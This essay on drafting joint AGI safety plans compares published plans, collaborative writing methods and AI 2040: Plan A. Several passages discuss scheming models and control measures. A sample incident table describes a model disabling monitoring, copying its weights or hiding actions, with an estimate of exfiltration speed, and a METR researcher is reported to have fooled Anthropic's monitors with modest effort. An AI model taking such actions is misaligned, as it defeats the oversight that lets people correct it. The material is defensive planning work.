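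For each topic in technical safety, the plan needs to state the intended result and the date it is due. A goal such as "by month four, monitors catch 95% of the sabotage that testers plant" lets people check whether the pause is succeeding, while "more research on monitoring" is too vague to check. Even the specific goal may mislead if testers plant sabotage that is too easy to find. The plan should also name the people and computers available for the work, since a pause that closed every research cluster could prevent the safety research it was meant to allow.

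The plan needs verification and enforcement because developers may gain by cheating. It has to specify what inspectors may see, how soon they would notice a violation, what penalty follows, and who can impose that penalty on a government.

A pause needs conditions for resuming work, or it will end when somebody loses patience. The writers have to decide what happens if people still disagree about whether the systems are safe when the six months end. Resuming work automatically would reward developers for dragging out the argument, while extending the pause automatically would reward people who want no AGI at all for doing the same. An automatic extension is safer if the evidence of danger is strong, but it makes developers less likely to sign.

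The power to stop everyone else's AI is valuable in itself, so the plan must state who holds it and who can take it away. Countries that give up their own AGI projects will also ask what they get in return, which could be access to the models or a share of the profits.

The plan should list its estimated costs and who will pay them, as a governor must when requesting federal aid. For a pause, the estimates should cover inspectors' salaries, lost revenue, and any delay to medical advances. If the plan omits these figures, opponents will supply their own.

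Finally, the plan needs a list of questions it cannot answer. The newcomer expected a visible flaw to attract help, both people and money. That is more likely if each question has an owner and a date. A laboratory could take on "How can inspectors tell a training run from ordinary use of a model?", but "How do we make the treaty work?" is too broad to assign to anyone.

### How the published plans compare

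Several existing plans contain some of these parts. Two, both from early 2025, are for companies. Hobbhahn's has one layer of measures he considers essential and another of measures he considers very important. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a technical research agenda.

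The others are mainly for governments. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, starts by preventing superintelligence for 20 years. MIRI published a draft international agreement in 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence between states. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international consortium that ran communications satellites. He describes his preferred design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. The table also has a row for *Plan A*, whose rules for chips come from Astral Codex Ten.

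| Plan | End state | Who must act | What starts or limits action | Verification | Power and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobbhahn** | AI that is not scheming does most safety research, and its weights are secure | AI companies, with government protection | Assumes that nobody will stop racing | Monitoring, evaluations and control of models | Mostly left aside |
| **Clymer** | Trustworthy AI takes over research, developers pause together, or Magma drops out | One responsible developer | AI makes software research over three times faster | Mostly the developer's own tests | Aims to prevent takeover by people as well as by AI |
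| **Google DeepMind** | AGI without severe harm from misuse or misalignment | The developer | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety cases, stress tests and monitoring | Mostly outside its scope |
| **A Narrow Path** | Powerful AI that stays under human control | Governments, then international bodies | Bans on dangerous kinds of AI, and licences | National and international regulators | International institutions oversee advanced AI |
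| **MIRI's draft** | No superintelligence until it can be built safely | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limits on training and on dangerous research | Tracking chips and checking their use | Current safe uses of AI continue |
| **MacAskill** | A multinational project builds AGI | The United States and partner countries | A treaty sets up the project | Oversight by member countries | Members share control and benefits |
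| **Superintelligence Strategy** | No state dares to make a sudden bid for dominance | Rival states | A rival's destabilising AI project | Intelligence gathering | A balance of power between states |
| **Plan A** | Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a long slowdown | The United States and China | Joint control of new chips, and known locations for existing ones | Data centres that both countries audit | More companies and countries share power |

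Hobbhahn's plan is the clearest about which technical work comes first. Its minimum aims are to keep thieves from getting the model weights and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. The first layer covers readable reasoning, monitoring, evaluations, research on scheming, security, and "control", which means using a model safely even if it is scheming. The second layer covers better training methods, basic research, openness about safety plans, and a safety-first culture.

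He also includes a branch that depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. While they can, monitoring is the main defence and control is the backup. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, control becomes the main defence and monitoring becomes the backup.

The plan is weaker on what happens outside the company. One reader noted that about nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a roughly comparable model, and asked how Hobbhahn would stop someone else from building an unsafe AI in a gap that short. Another pointed out that the security he asks for, level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, would probably not stop the most capable states if they made stealing the weights a top priority.

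A third reader objected to the claim that leaving out any essential measure would very likely end in catastrophe. Hobbhahn agreed that he meant the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should take. A probability next to each measure would have prevented the confusion between these two very different claims.

The strongest part of Clymer's plan is its account of when priorities should change. At first, Magma improves its models about as fast as it can and avoids safety measures that would slow it by more than about 5%. It spends most of its safety budget on preparation: warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. Clymer argues that slowing down early achieves little, and that AI will later make safety research much faster. If AI made this research ten times faster for eight months, Magma would make more than six years' worth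 of progress.

Once AI makes Magma's software research more than three times faster, the company starts working towards one of three outcomes. It can hand research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its human researchers, or join a long coordinated pause, which Clymer would prefer if it is achievable. If neither is possible, it can slow down alone and let others overtake it, which would free up resources for safety and make its warnings more credible. Clymer finds it hard to write rules for choosing between these outcomes, so the plan is least specific about the most dangerous stage.

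A plan written for one responsible developer also has a problem, because every developer can believe that it is the responsible one. If three companies all follow Magma's first rule, they will race. Clymer's plan makes most sense for a company that has good evidence, preferably from outsiders, that it is more careful than its rivals.

Google DeepMind's agenda goes deeper into the technical work than either. To guard against misalignment, developers first try to train a model that does what people intend, then monitor and restrict it in case the training fails. The agenda also states its assumptions, such as that AI will improve without sudden large jumps. But it mostly leaves aside structural risks, which arise when many people and organisations interact and no single one is at fault. It therefore fails the newcomer's test, because another developer could ignore its methods even if they all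 worked. A technical agenda doesn't need to pass that test, though.

The plans for governments have nearly the opposite strengths. *A Narrow Path* has the most complete sequence, in which governments first prevent superintelligence, then use the pause to build stable international institutions, and only then develop powerful AI under human control. Its most doubtful assumption is that regulators can hold AI back for long enough. They can monitor large data centres, but they will find it much harder to stop people from discovering better algorithms.

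MIRI's draft does more to address that problem by restricting some research as well as the size of training runs. It is the strongest of these plans on verification, because it assumes that the parties don't trust each other. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. Its account of how the world would eventually get from the halt to safe superintelligence is less developed.

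*Superintelligence Strategy* needs less agreement than either. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival overwhelming power, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. They also propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening the American economy and military. Deterrence gives states a reason to hold back even when they distrust each other, but a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance could start a war.

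MacAskill's proposal is the most useful on sharing power, which most of the company plans avoid. He tentatively thinks an international project is both feasible and desirable. He expects the specifics of his draft treaty to be wrong, but he made them concrete so that people could judge whether the idea might work. This is a sensible way to write a first draft, since readers can argue with a voting rule more easily than with a promise of fair governance. However, a project that excluded China might look to Beijing like the sort of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage.

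The writers of a joint plan would have to choose between existing proposals that conflict. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, while Clymer and Hobbhahn both count on AI to do much of the safety research. Hobbhahn's monitoring and security measures are much easier to agree on, because they would be useful in a race, during a slowdown or inside an international project. A group that disagreed about the end state could start by drafting those measures.

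### A sample entry

The table below illustrates one contingency in full: strong evidence that a deployed model is misaligned. The offices, deadlines and thresholds are invented. "Deployed" here includes use by the developer's own staff. The July 2026 breach at OpenAI began in a test environment, so an entry that covered only models sold to the public would not have applied to it.

| Part | Illustrative entry |
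|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Logs show that a model tried to disable its monitoring, copy its weights or hide an action from its overseers, and no user or tester had told it to. Any employee or outside evaluator can report this. |
| **Who decides** | The duty officer can isolate the model immediately. The incident lead, who does not report to the sales or product teams, decides on everything else. Two named deputies can take over. |
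| **Deadline** | A second team checks the logs within 4 hours of the report. The incident lead decides within 6 hours. If nobody decides by then, the model loses its access to the internet and other tools for all users. |
| **First actions** | The duty officer cuts the model's outside connections and stops it from doing AI research. Staff cancel every password and key it could have used, and save its weights and logs. Hospitals and other essential users switch to an older model. Nobody uses the suspect model to investigate itself. |
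| **Who is told** | Affected customers hear at once, the national AI safety institute within 12 hours, other developers within 24 and the public within 72. |
| **What ends the emergency** | Investigators find the cause, the repaired model passes new tests that outside evaluators choose, and the evaluators and incident lead both sign. Otherwise the company retires the model after 30 days. If the logs turn out to have an innocent explanation, the lead and one outside evaluator can restore the model the same day. |
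| **Who pays** | The company covers its own lost sales and the cost of the outside evaluators. |
| **Unresolved question** | How can investigators tell a hidden goal from a clumsy attempt to finish a task? |

The duty officer has to act alone because a model can escape quickly. FEMA has teams that can reach a disaster within 12 hours of notice, which is quick for a hurricane, but a terabyte of model weights could leave over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Even a duty officer may be too slow to stop that, so the company would also want software that blocks large transfers automatically.

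The later steps require more evidence because they cost more. Suppose that isolating the model for a day costs $50 million, retiring it costs $2 billion, and leaving a misaligned model running would cause $10 billion in damage. If either step would prevent all of that damage, isolation is worth its cost once the chance of misalignment exceeds 0.5%, and retirement once it exceeds 20%. The company should therefore isolate the model well before it is sure that the model is misaligned. If the possible damage includes human extinction, no realistic dollar figure can represent it, and both thresholds should be much lower.

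The 30-day limit is probably the part a company would resist most. Investigators may need longer to understand a strange failure, and retiring a good model would waste a lot of money. But without a limit, the company could keep the case open until customers lost interest and then quietly restore the model. As a compromise, outside evaluators could extend the deadline once, provided they publish their reasons and the model stays isolated.

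## Writing the plan with many authors

When existing plans conflict, somebody has to choose between them and write the choice down. Every method of joint writing leaves one person or a small group to decide what goes into the next draft. The methods differ mainly in how everyone else can influence that person or group, and in what happens when people still disagree.

### A small team that asks around

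A few people can interview many others, merge their views and show them the result. *The plan experiment* would have worked this way, and the AI Futures Project also had a single team write *Plan A*.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, kept a detailed record of how a small team wrote a set of scenarios about advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. Planners would face similar choices, although scenarios are not plans. The team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. It cut them to nine that were fairly independent and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible futures. It then threw out futures it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types. Outside experts commented along the way.

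To save time, the team judged pairs and triplets of answers instead of whole futures. A single judgement can matter a great deal, because ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 futures. For example, CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. Because CFG published its reasons, people who favour open models can object that this choice decides the argument in advance.

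This method is quick and tends to produce a coherent text, but it works badly if the team mostly talks to people who already agree with it. To catch misunderstandings, the team could send contributors the passages meant to represent their views. It could also publish any objections it rejects.

### Evidence that companies keep secret

A small team can also collect information that companies would never give to a thousand people. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages about the whole industry, as described by Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The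 four rivals may have taken part partly because criticism of an industry embarrasses each company less than criticism of that company alone.

The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An outsider could hardly have learned this from published documents.

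Very few people may see such material. The general rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sort information into six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they call it by a codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. Staff should not confirm that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out the rest by elimination. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also reduce the number of critics. Cotra's complaint about the months when only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the companies' answers shows how serious that drawback can be.

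Companies may also want to cut the published text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under different terms. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. These terms are better for readers, even if the company cuts more, because readers know when something is missing.

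On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Both reviews came out later, but Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on theirs before the announcement and did not have that access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

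A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the unredacted version of a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for Anthropic on 4 December because the redacted information could help other developers go faster. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He has a point, since a good reason not to publish something may not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in private. A planning team should agree with the companies at the start on who else may see the redacted parts.

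Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that people have tried to share evidence directly between companies and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Researchers at AI companies mostly learn about their rivals' safety work from public documents, which are often too vague for them to copy the work. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own opinions and judge which evaluators are good.

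### A text that stays until a better one wins

The newcomer on the EA Forum proposed a "king of the hill" procedure. The best available plan would have a fixed place on the forum. When people disagreed about part of it, those who knew the subject would debate that part separately, and readers would vote on the arguments until one won. Answers to narrow questions would help answer broader ones. The top-level plan would change only with broad agreement on a replacement, and an archive would record the reasons for each decision.

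When people can't agree, the old text stays. This avoids deadlock, but it favours whichever plan is published first. The newcomer thought one of the most compelling objections to the idea was the difficulty of maintaining a central plan and reaching consensus.

Voting can also go round in circles. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups, which rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
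|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Pause | Licensing | Resilience |
| **Group 2** | Licensing | Resilience | Pause |
| **Group 3** | Resilience | Pause | Licensing |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer a pause to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to resilience, and two-thirds prefer resilience to a pause. Whichever plan is in place, two-thirds would vote to replace it with another. Requiring a majority of more than two-thirds would stop the cycle, but the first plan adopted would stay permanently.

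AI-Plans, a website that collects AI safety plans, has tried part of this. Users can criticise the plans and vote on them, and the team has held contests for the best critiques. In a separate forum discussion, a newcomer said they could not find out who had created the site, who moderated it or how it ranked plans. Someone from the team answered that they were rebuilding it. These details matter because whoever sets the ranking rule on such a site has much of the control over what a joint plan says. The newcomer admired the site but found no plan that the field had united behind.

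### Expert panels with outside reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list two lead writers, with chapter leads, core writers and a larger writing group under them. A secretariat inside the UK AI Security Institute supported them, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

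Governments could advise on the plan without controlling its content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to its advisory panel, while the experts had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the text later but lets them haggle over every sentence.

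The experts' freedom probably depends on the report asking little of anyone. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes. Writers who disagree about pausing AI can still agree on what a test found, or describe both readings of it. If the experts had to set the test score at which every developer must stop, governments would want much more than an advisory role.

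The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, went a small step further by setting priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore that April, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from rival developers. The organisers circulated a draft beforehand and revised it after written comments and discussion at the meeting. The final document covers research on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them once they are in use. It is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between the United States and China, though agreeing that a topic deserves more research is much easier than agreeing to stop something.

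### Negotiation under an official chair

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a negotiated plan. AI companies can adopt its commitments to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The work began in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society. The European Commission had already received almost 430 submissions in a consultation and picked independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs after an open call. Thirteen of them drafted the text.

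Participants joined four working groups, which met after each draft. The chairs also received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, 35 days later. One person spending half an hour on each submission would have needed 177 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them all. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text in July, about two months late.

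Because the drafts were public, anyone can follow a provision from one draft to the next. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, traced a measure on AI outputs that resemble copyrighted works. Civil society groups also followed how the drafts treated fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination.

| Version | Risks to fundamental rights | Outputs that resemble copyrighted works |
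|---|---|---|
| **First draft** | Large-scale discrimination is on the main list of risks | The measure also covers products that other companies build on a model |
| **Second draft** | Discrimination moves to a list of additional risks to consider | The measure covers only the model itself |
| **Third draft** | These risks stay on the optional list | The measure targets models that memorise their training data |
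| **Final text** | These risks stay off the main list, but companies must look for further risks themselves | Companies commit to safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material |

Comments changed the text. The drafters deleted the original copyright measure after both AI companies and civil society groups criticized it. COMMUNIA thought the measure would have forced companies to filter outputs. On fundamental rights, the critics got only part of what they wanted. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the AI Act counts harm to these rights as a systemic risk. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final wording as an attempt at compromise.

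The chairs settled disputes by choosing the wording, and a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), 24 companies had signed by early 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had not. The public drafts and working groups would be fairly easy to copy for an AGI plan, but it would be harder to copy the law behind them, which gave companies a reason to take part.

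### Open surveys and consultations

A survey can reach people the organisers wouldn't have thought to invite. David Wood ran an open survey in Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* to feed into a study of AGI by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. He used a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer questions, read one another's comments and can then revise their answers. The rounds continue until they produce little that is new.

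Wood selected comments for their quality because he did not want an opinion poll, so participants had to trust him to choose fairly. The survey was most useful for showing why people disagreed. One question was about the chance that AI would rapidly kill a billion people within ten years of AGI. One participant thought that halting progress would raise the danger, because society learns from small failures while AI is still weak. Another thought that an AGI that lacked human values and escaped human control would almost certainly wipe people out. A planner could turn this disagreement into a research question, such as whether failures in weak systems predict failures in strong ones.

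Government consultations are larger and give contributors less control. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and more than 10,000 comments arrived in about five weeks. Officials published the comments in April and the plan, with more than 90 proposed actions, in July. Many individuals objected to companies training AI on copyrighted work, a subject the plan did not address. American agencies have to respond to significant comments when they make formal regulations, but not when they only request information, as in this case. It is therefore hard to tell which comments affected the plan.

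### Randomly chosen citizens

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot and adjust the group so that it resembles the population. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways for groups to make decisions, proposed an assembly on when companies should release language models. It also recommended Pol.is, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's short statements. The software finds statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree, and Taiwan has used it to prepare legislation.

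In 2023 the project and Anthropic used Pol.is to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which rules an AI system should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles, about half of which overlapped with its own. The exercise shows that public input can be used to train a model, but the participants voted online and had little chance to deliberate.

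France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people, who met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but he rejected some at once and the government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. The sponsor of an assembly on AGI could easily treat its recommendations the same way unless it promises in advance to answer each one and publishes its reasons for rejecting any.

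Citizens have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should share the benefits, because these are questions of value. But there is no reason to expect 150 randomly chosen people to design a good chip inspection. Even on questions of value, whoever chooses the expert speakers has a lot of influence, so rival camps should each choose some of the speakers.

### Chips and telescopes

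The semiconductor industry wrote joint plans for more than 20 years. American companies began a shared technology roadmap in the early 1990s, and industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined by the end of the decade. Engineers from rival chipmakers, their suppliers and universities agreed on what chips would need to look like up to 15 years ahead. The roadmap's tables marked a target white if the industry already knew how to manufacture it, yellow if it had a known solution, and red if it had none. Suppliers could see which machines their customers would want, and researchers could see which problems were still open.

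The roadmap had visible effects, but it is hard to say how large they were. New generations of chips arrived about every three years before the mid-1990s and about every two years for some time afterwards. The economist Dale Jorgenson linked this change to a much faster fall in prices. Competition explains part of the speed-up, and the roadmap seems to have sharpened that competition because companies tried to beat its dates. If an AGI plan gives dates for new capabilities, developers may race to beat them too, so it would be safer to give dates only for security and safety work.

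Each edition of the roadmap carried a notice saying that it was for technology assessment only and ignored commercial considerations for individual products. An AGI plan might need similar limits, given the antitrust suit over the calls to slow down. The international roadmap ended in 2016. By then, only a few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips, and they needed a shared document less and had more to keep secret from one another.

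American astronomers have ranked their most important projects about once a decade since the 1960s. They submitted more than 860 papers for the survey the National Academies published in 2021. Thirteen panels reviewed the papers, and a steering committee of about 20 people made the final choices. This gave NASA and other agencies a short list that the field had agreed to support.

The lists have strongly influenced what gets built. The James Webb Space Telescope was the top priority among large projects in the 2001 survey and launched 20 years later. The Roman Space Telescope led the list of large space projects in 2010. The first Trump administration proposed cancelling it in three budgets in a row, and Congress funded it every time. Congress had other reasons too, such as jobs and money already spent, but a ranked list makes it harder for officials to claim that scientists don't know what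 they want.

The surveys have also made expensive mistakes. The 2001 survey put the cost of the Webb telescope at about $1 billion. It ended up costing around $10 billion, and the overrun delayed other projects. Later surveys used independent cost estimates. An AGI plan should too, since people who want a measure adopted will tend to underestimate its cost.

Astronomers accept losing a vote partly because they depend on the same few funders and will get another chance in ten years. Rival AI developers have different funders and may not expect a second chance. A ranked list would therefore probably work better for publicly funded safety research than for deciding which company should slow down.

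### How joint drafts go wrong

People can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this the "Illusion of Consensus" and argue that it affects most talk of AGI. In the Transpolitica survey, for example, one participant defined AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human, another as AI that can solve any task better than any human, and a third as AI that could improve itself into superintelligence. All three could sign a promise to pause "when AGI arrives" and then disagree by years about when to pause.

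Before anyone signs, planners can test whether the parties agree on what would trigger the pause. They could describe ten imaginary AI systems and ask each party separately which ones would trigger it. If the parties disagree about four of the ten, they have agreed only on the wording and still need to settle the trigger. Another warning sign is that opposing camps praise the same clause for incompatible reasons.

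Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see disagreement not as a problem in itself but as a sign that people hold conflicting values and should discuss them openly. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal seems likely to create the same illusion, because almost anyone could accept it, including a company that wants to build superintelligence next year and a campaigner who wants to ban it. Their demand for specific goals is more useful to someone drafting a plan.

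Another danger is capture, where the participants with the most staff gradually shape the text to suit themselves. A large company can send a lawyer and an engineer to every meeting, but a charity with two employees can attend only some of them. In the EU process, AI companies also had special workshops with the chairs at each stage. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded after an investigation that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

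These critics were parties to the dispute, and the companies' access does not prove that they influenced the text. The drafters also needed the companies' knowledge of their own models, and the AI Act gave the companies a leading role. Some changes were the opposite of what one would expect if the companies had captured the process. The law firm Freshfields found that the final version of the copyright chapter replaced promises of "best efforts" with firm commitments. The organisers tried to balance the process by sharing minutes of the company workshops with all participants, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for extra workshops with civil society.

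The clearest warning sign of capture is an important change that no public comment or meeting minutes explain, especially close to the deadline. Drafters can make such changes easier to spot by keeping a log that links every change to the comment or meeting behind it. They could also pay small organisations for the time they spend on the plan.

A jointly written plan can fail if its drafters settle objections by deleting duties. Suppose a first draft contains 40 duties that someone could check, each with a named party and a deadline, and draws 30 objections. The second draft draws only three objections but contains only 12 such duties. The drafters may feel close to agreement when they have removed most of what the plan required. They should count the duties as well as the objections. Diplomats often put disputed wording in square brackets and leave the alternatives side by side. The plan's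 drafters could do the same for a while, or publish a minority version of a clause, so that readers can see what the disagreement is about.

Another problem with open consultations is that a few people can impersonate thousands. When the American communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used a language model that wrote far worse than current ones to submit 1,001 comments on a healthcare proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance.

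A flood of fake comments does harm even if the organisers don't treat comments as votes, because it hides the good ones. If 350 careful submissions arrive along with 35,000 fake ones, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten of the careful ones. Signs of a flood include a sudden rush of comments, and many that make the same points in the same order with different wording. AI can group similar comments so that people read each argument once, but the organisers should check samples by hand, because discarding comments affects what goes into the plan. Checking commenters' identities would also help, though it might silence employees who want to criticise their own company. Many honest people use AI to improve their writing, so AI-written text alone is a poor reason to reject a comment.

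### Which method for which part

The parts of a plan need different knowledge and different kinds of consent, so no single way of writing them suits them all. For example, citizens could decide how much risk is tolerable, and an expert panel could then propose a limit on a test score to keep the risk below that level. Developers and governments would negotiate who has to act when a model reaches that score. A small team would still have to fit the parts together. If it changes the meaning of a clause, it should return the clause to the people who wrote it.

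| Part of the plan | Method | How to settle disagreement | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals and acceptable risk** | Randomly chosen citizens | Vote, and publish the minority view | The sponsor ignores the result |
| **Public evidence about risk** | Expert panel with outside reviewers | The lead writers describe both readings | The panel avoids saying what follows |
| **Confidential evidence** | Small team with access to companies | The team decides and discloses any redactions | Too few people can check the work |
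| **Triggers** | Expert panel, with comments from developers | Test each definition on imaginary cases | People use one word for different events |
| **Duties and deadlines** | Negotiation under an independent chair | The chair picks the wording, and parties may refuse to sign | Late changes that nobody explains |
| **Research priorities and budgets** | Ranked survey of the field | A steering committee chooses, using independent cost estimates | Supporters underestimate costs |
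| **Alternative strategies** | Standing text that challengers can replace | A large majority must prefer the replacement | The first text stays because it was first |
| **Open questions** | Open survey in several rounds | Keep rival answers until there is evidence | Fake comments bury useful ones |

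## How one published plan, AI 2040: Plan A, stood up to criticism

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is the best test so far of what happens when a small team publishes a detailed plan. It came out on 9 July 2026 as a story of about 90 pages with more than a dozen supplements. Within weeks, critics had attacked nearly every part of it, sometimes for opposite reasons.

Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Press coverage usually led with Daniel Kokotajlo, who supplied many of the ideas and wrote much of the story. Romeo Dean led the research on verification, Brendan Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Eli Lifland managed the work and wrote several supplements. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed some passages but stayed off the author list, partly so that he could discuss the plan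 more freely.

Outsiders who commented on the plan before publication included the AI researcher Richard Ngo, the writer Andy Masley, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, and Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Three of these four later criticised the plan in public.

### Writing the plan as a story

The team had already described its method, "scenario scrutiny", in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. An author writes a story, with dates, in which a proposal makes the world better. After each step, the author asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story has already done what best serves their interests. If the story stops being plausible, the author has found a weak point in the proposal.

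One proposal is that the United States should beat China to AGI. In a story where it does, China begins a crash programme that will catch up in a year, and the author has to decide what America does with that year. America could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth, and "win the race" is no help in choosing between them.

The method also changed *Plan A* itself. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this scene, they realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now. Alexander thinks the technology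 would take one to two years to get ready, so the work would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029.

AI 2040: Plan A acknowledges that a plausible story is only a minimum standard. The story follows one path out of many, and its detail can make that path seem more likely than it is. One reader also objected that the method assumes leaders will follow their country's interests, when a personal insult from Xi Jinping might affect American policy more than any of those interests would.

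Kokotajlo would like planners to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. In an August interview with Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, he gave the example of Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese war game, the player in charge of the American fleet waited to the north and destroyed the attackers. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know the Japanese were coming, but the Americans did know and won the battle. A war game therefore helps only if the planners take its result seriously.

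### The story from 2027 to 2040

Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president offers China a deal. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. New training pauses, though customers can still use existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined.

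In Plan A, research restarts in 2030 under four principles: buy time, publish almost all research, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. To keep progress reversible, governments steer companies towards bigger data centres and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm.

If the deal collapses, America and China can each destroy the other's new data centres, which Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The data centres have kill switches that both governments can use. In case someone sabotages the switches, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them. The owner would presumably destroy its chips before they could be seized.

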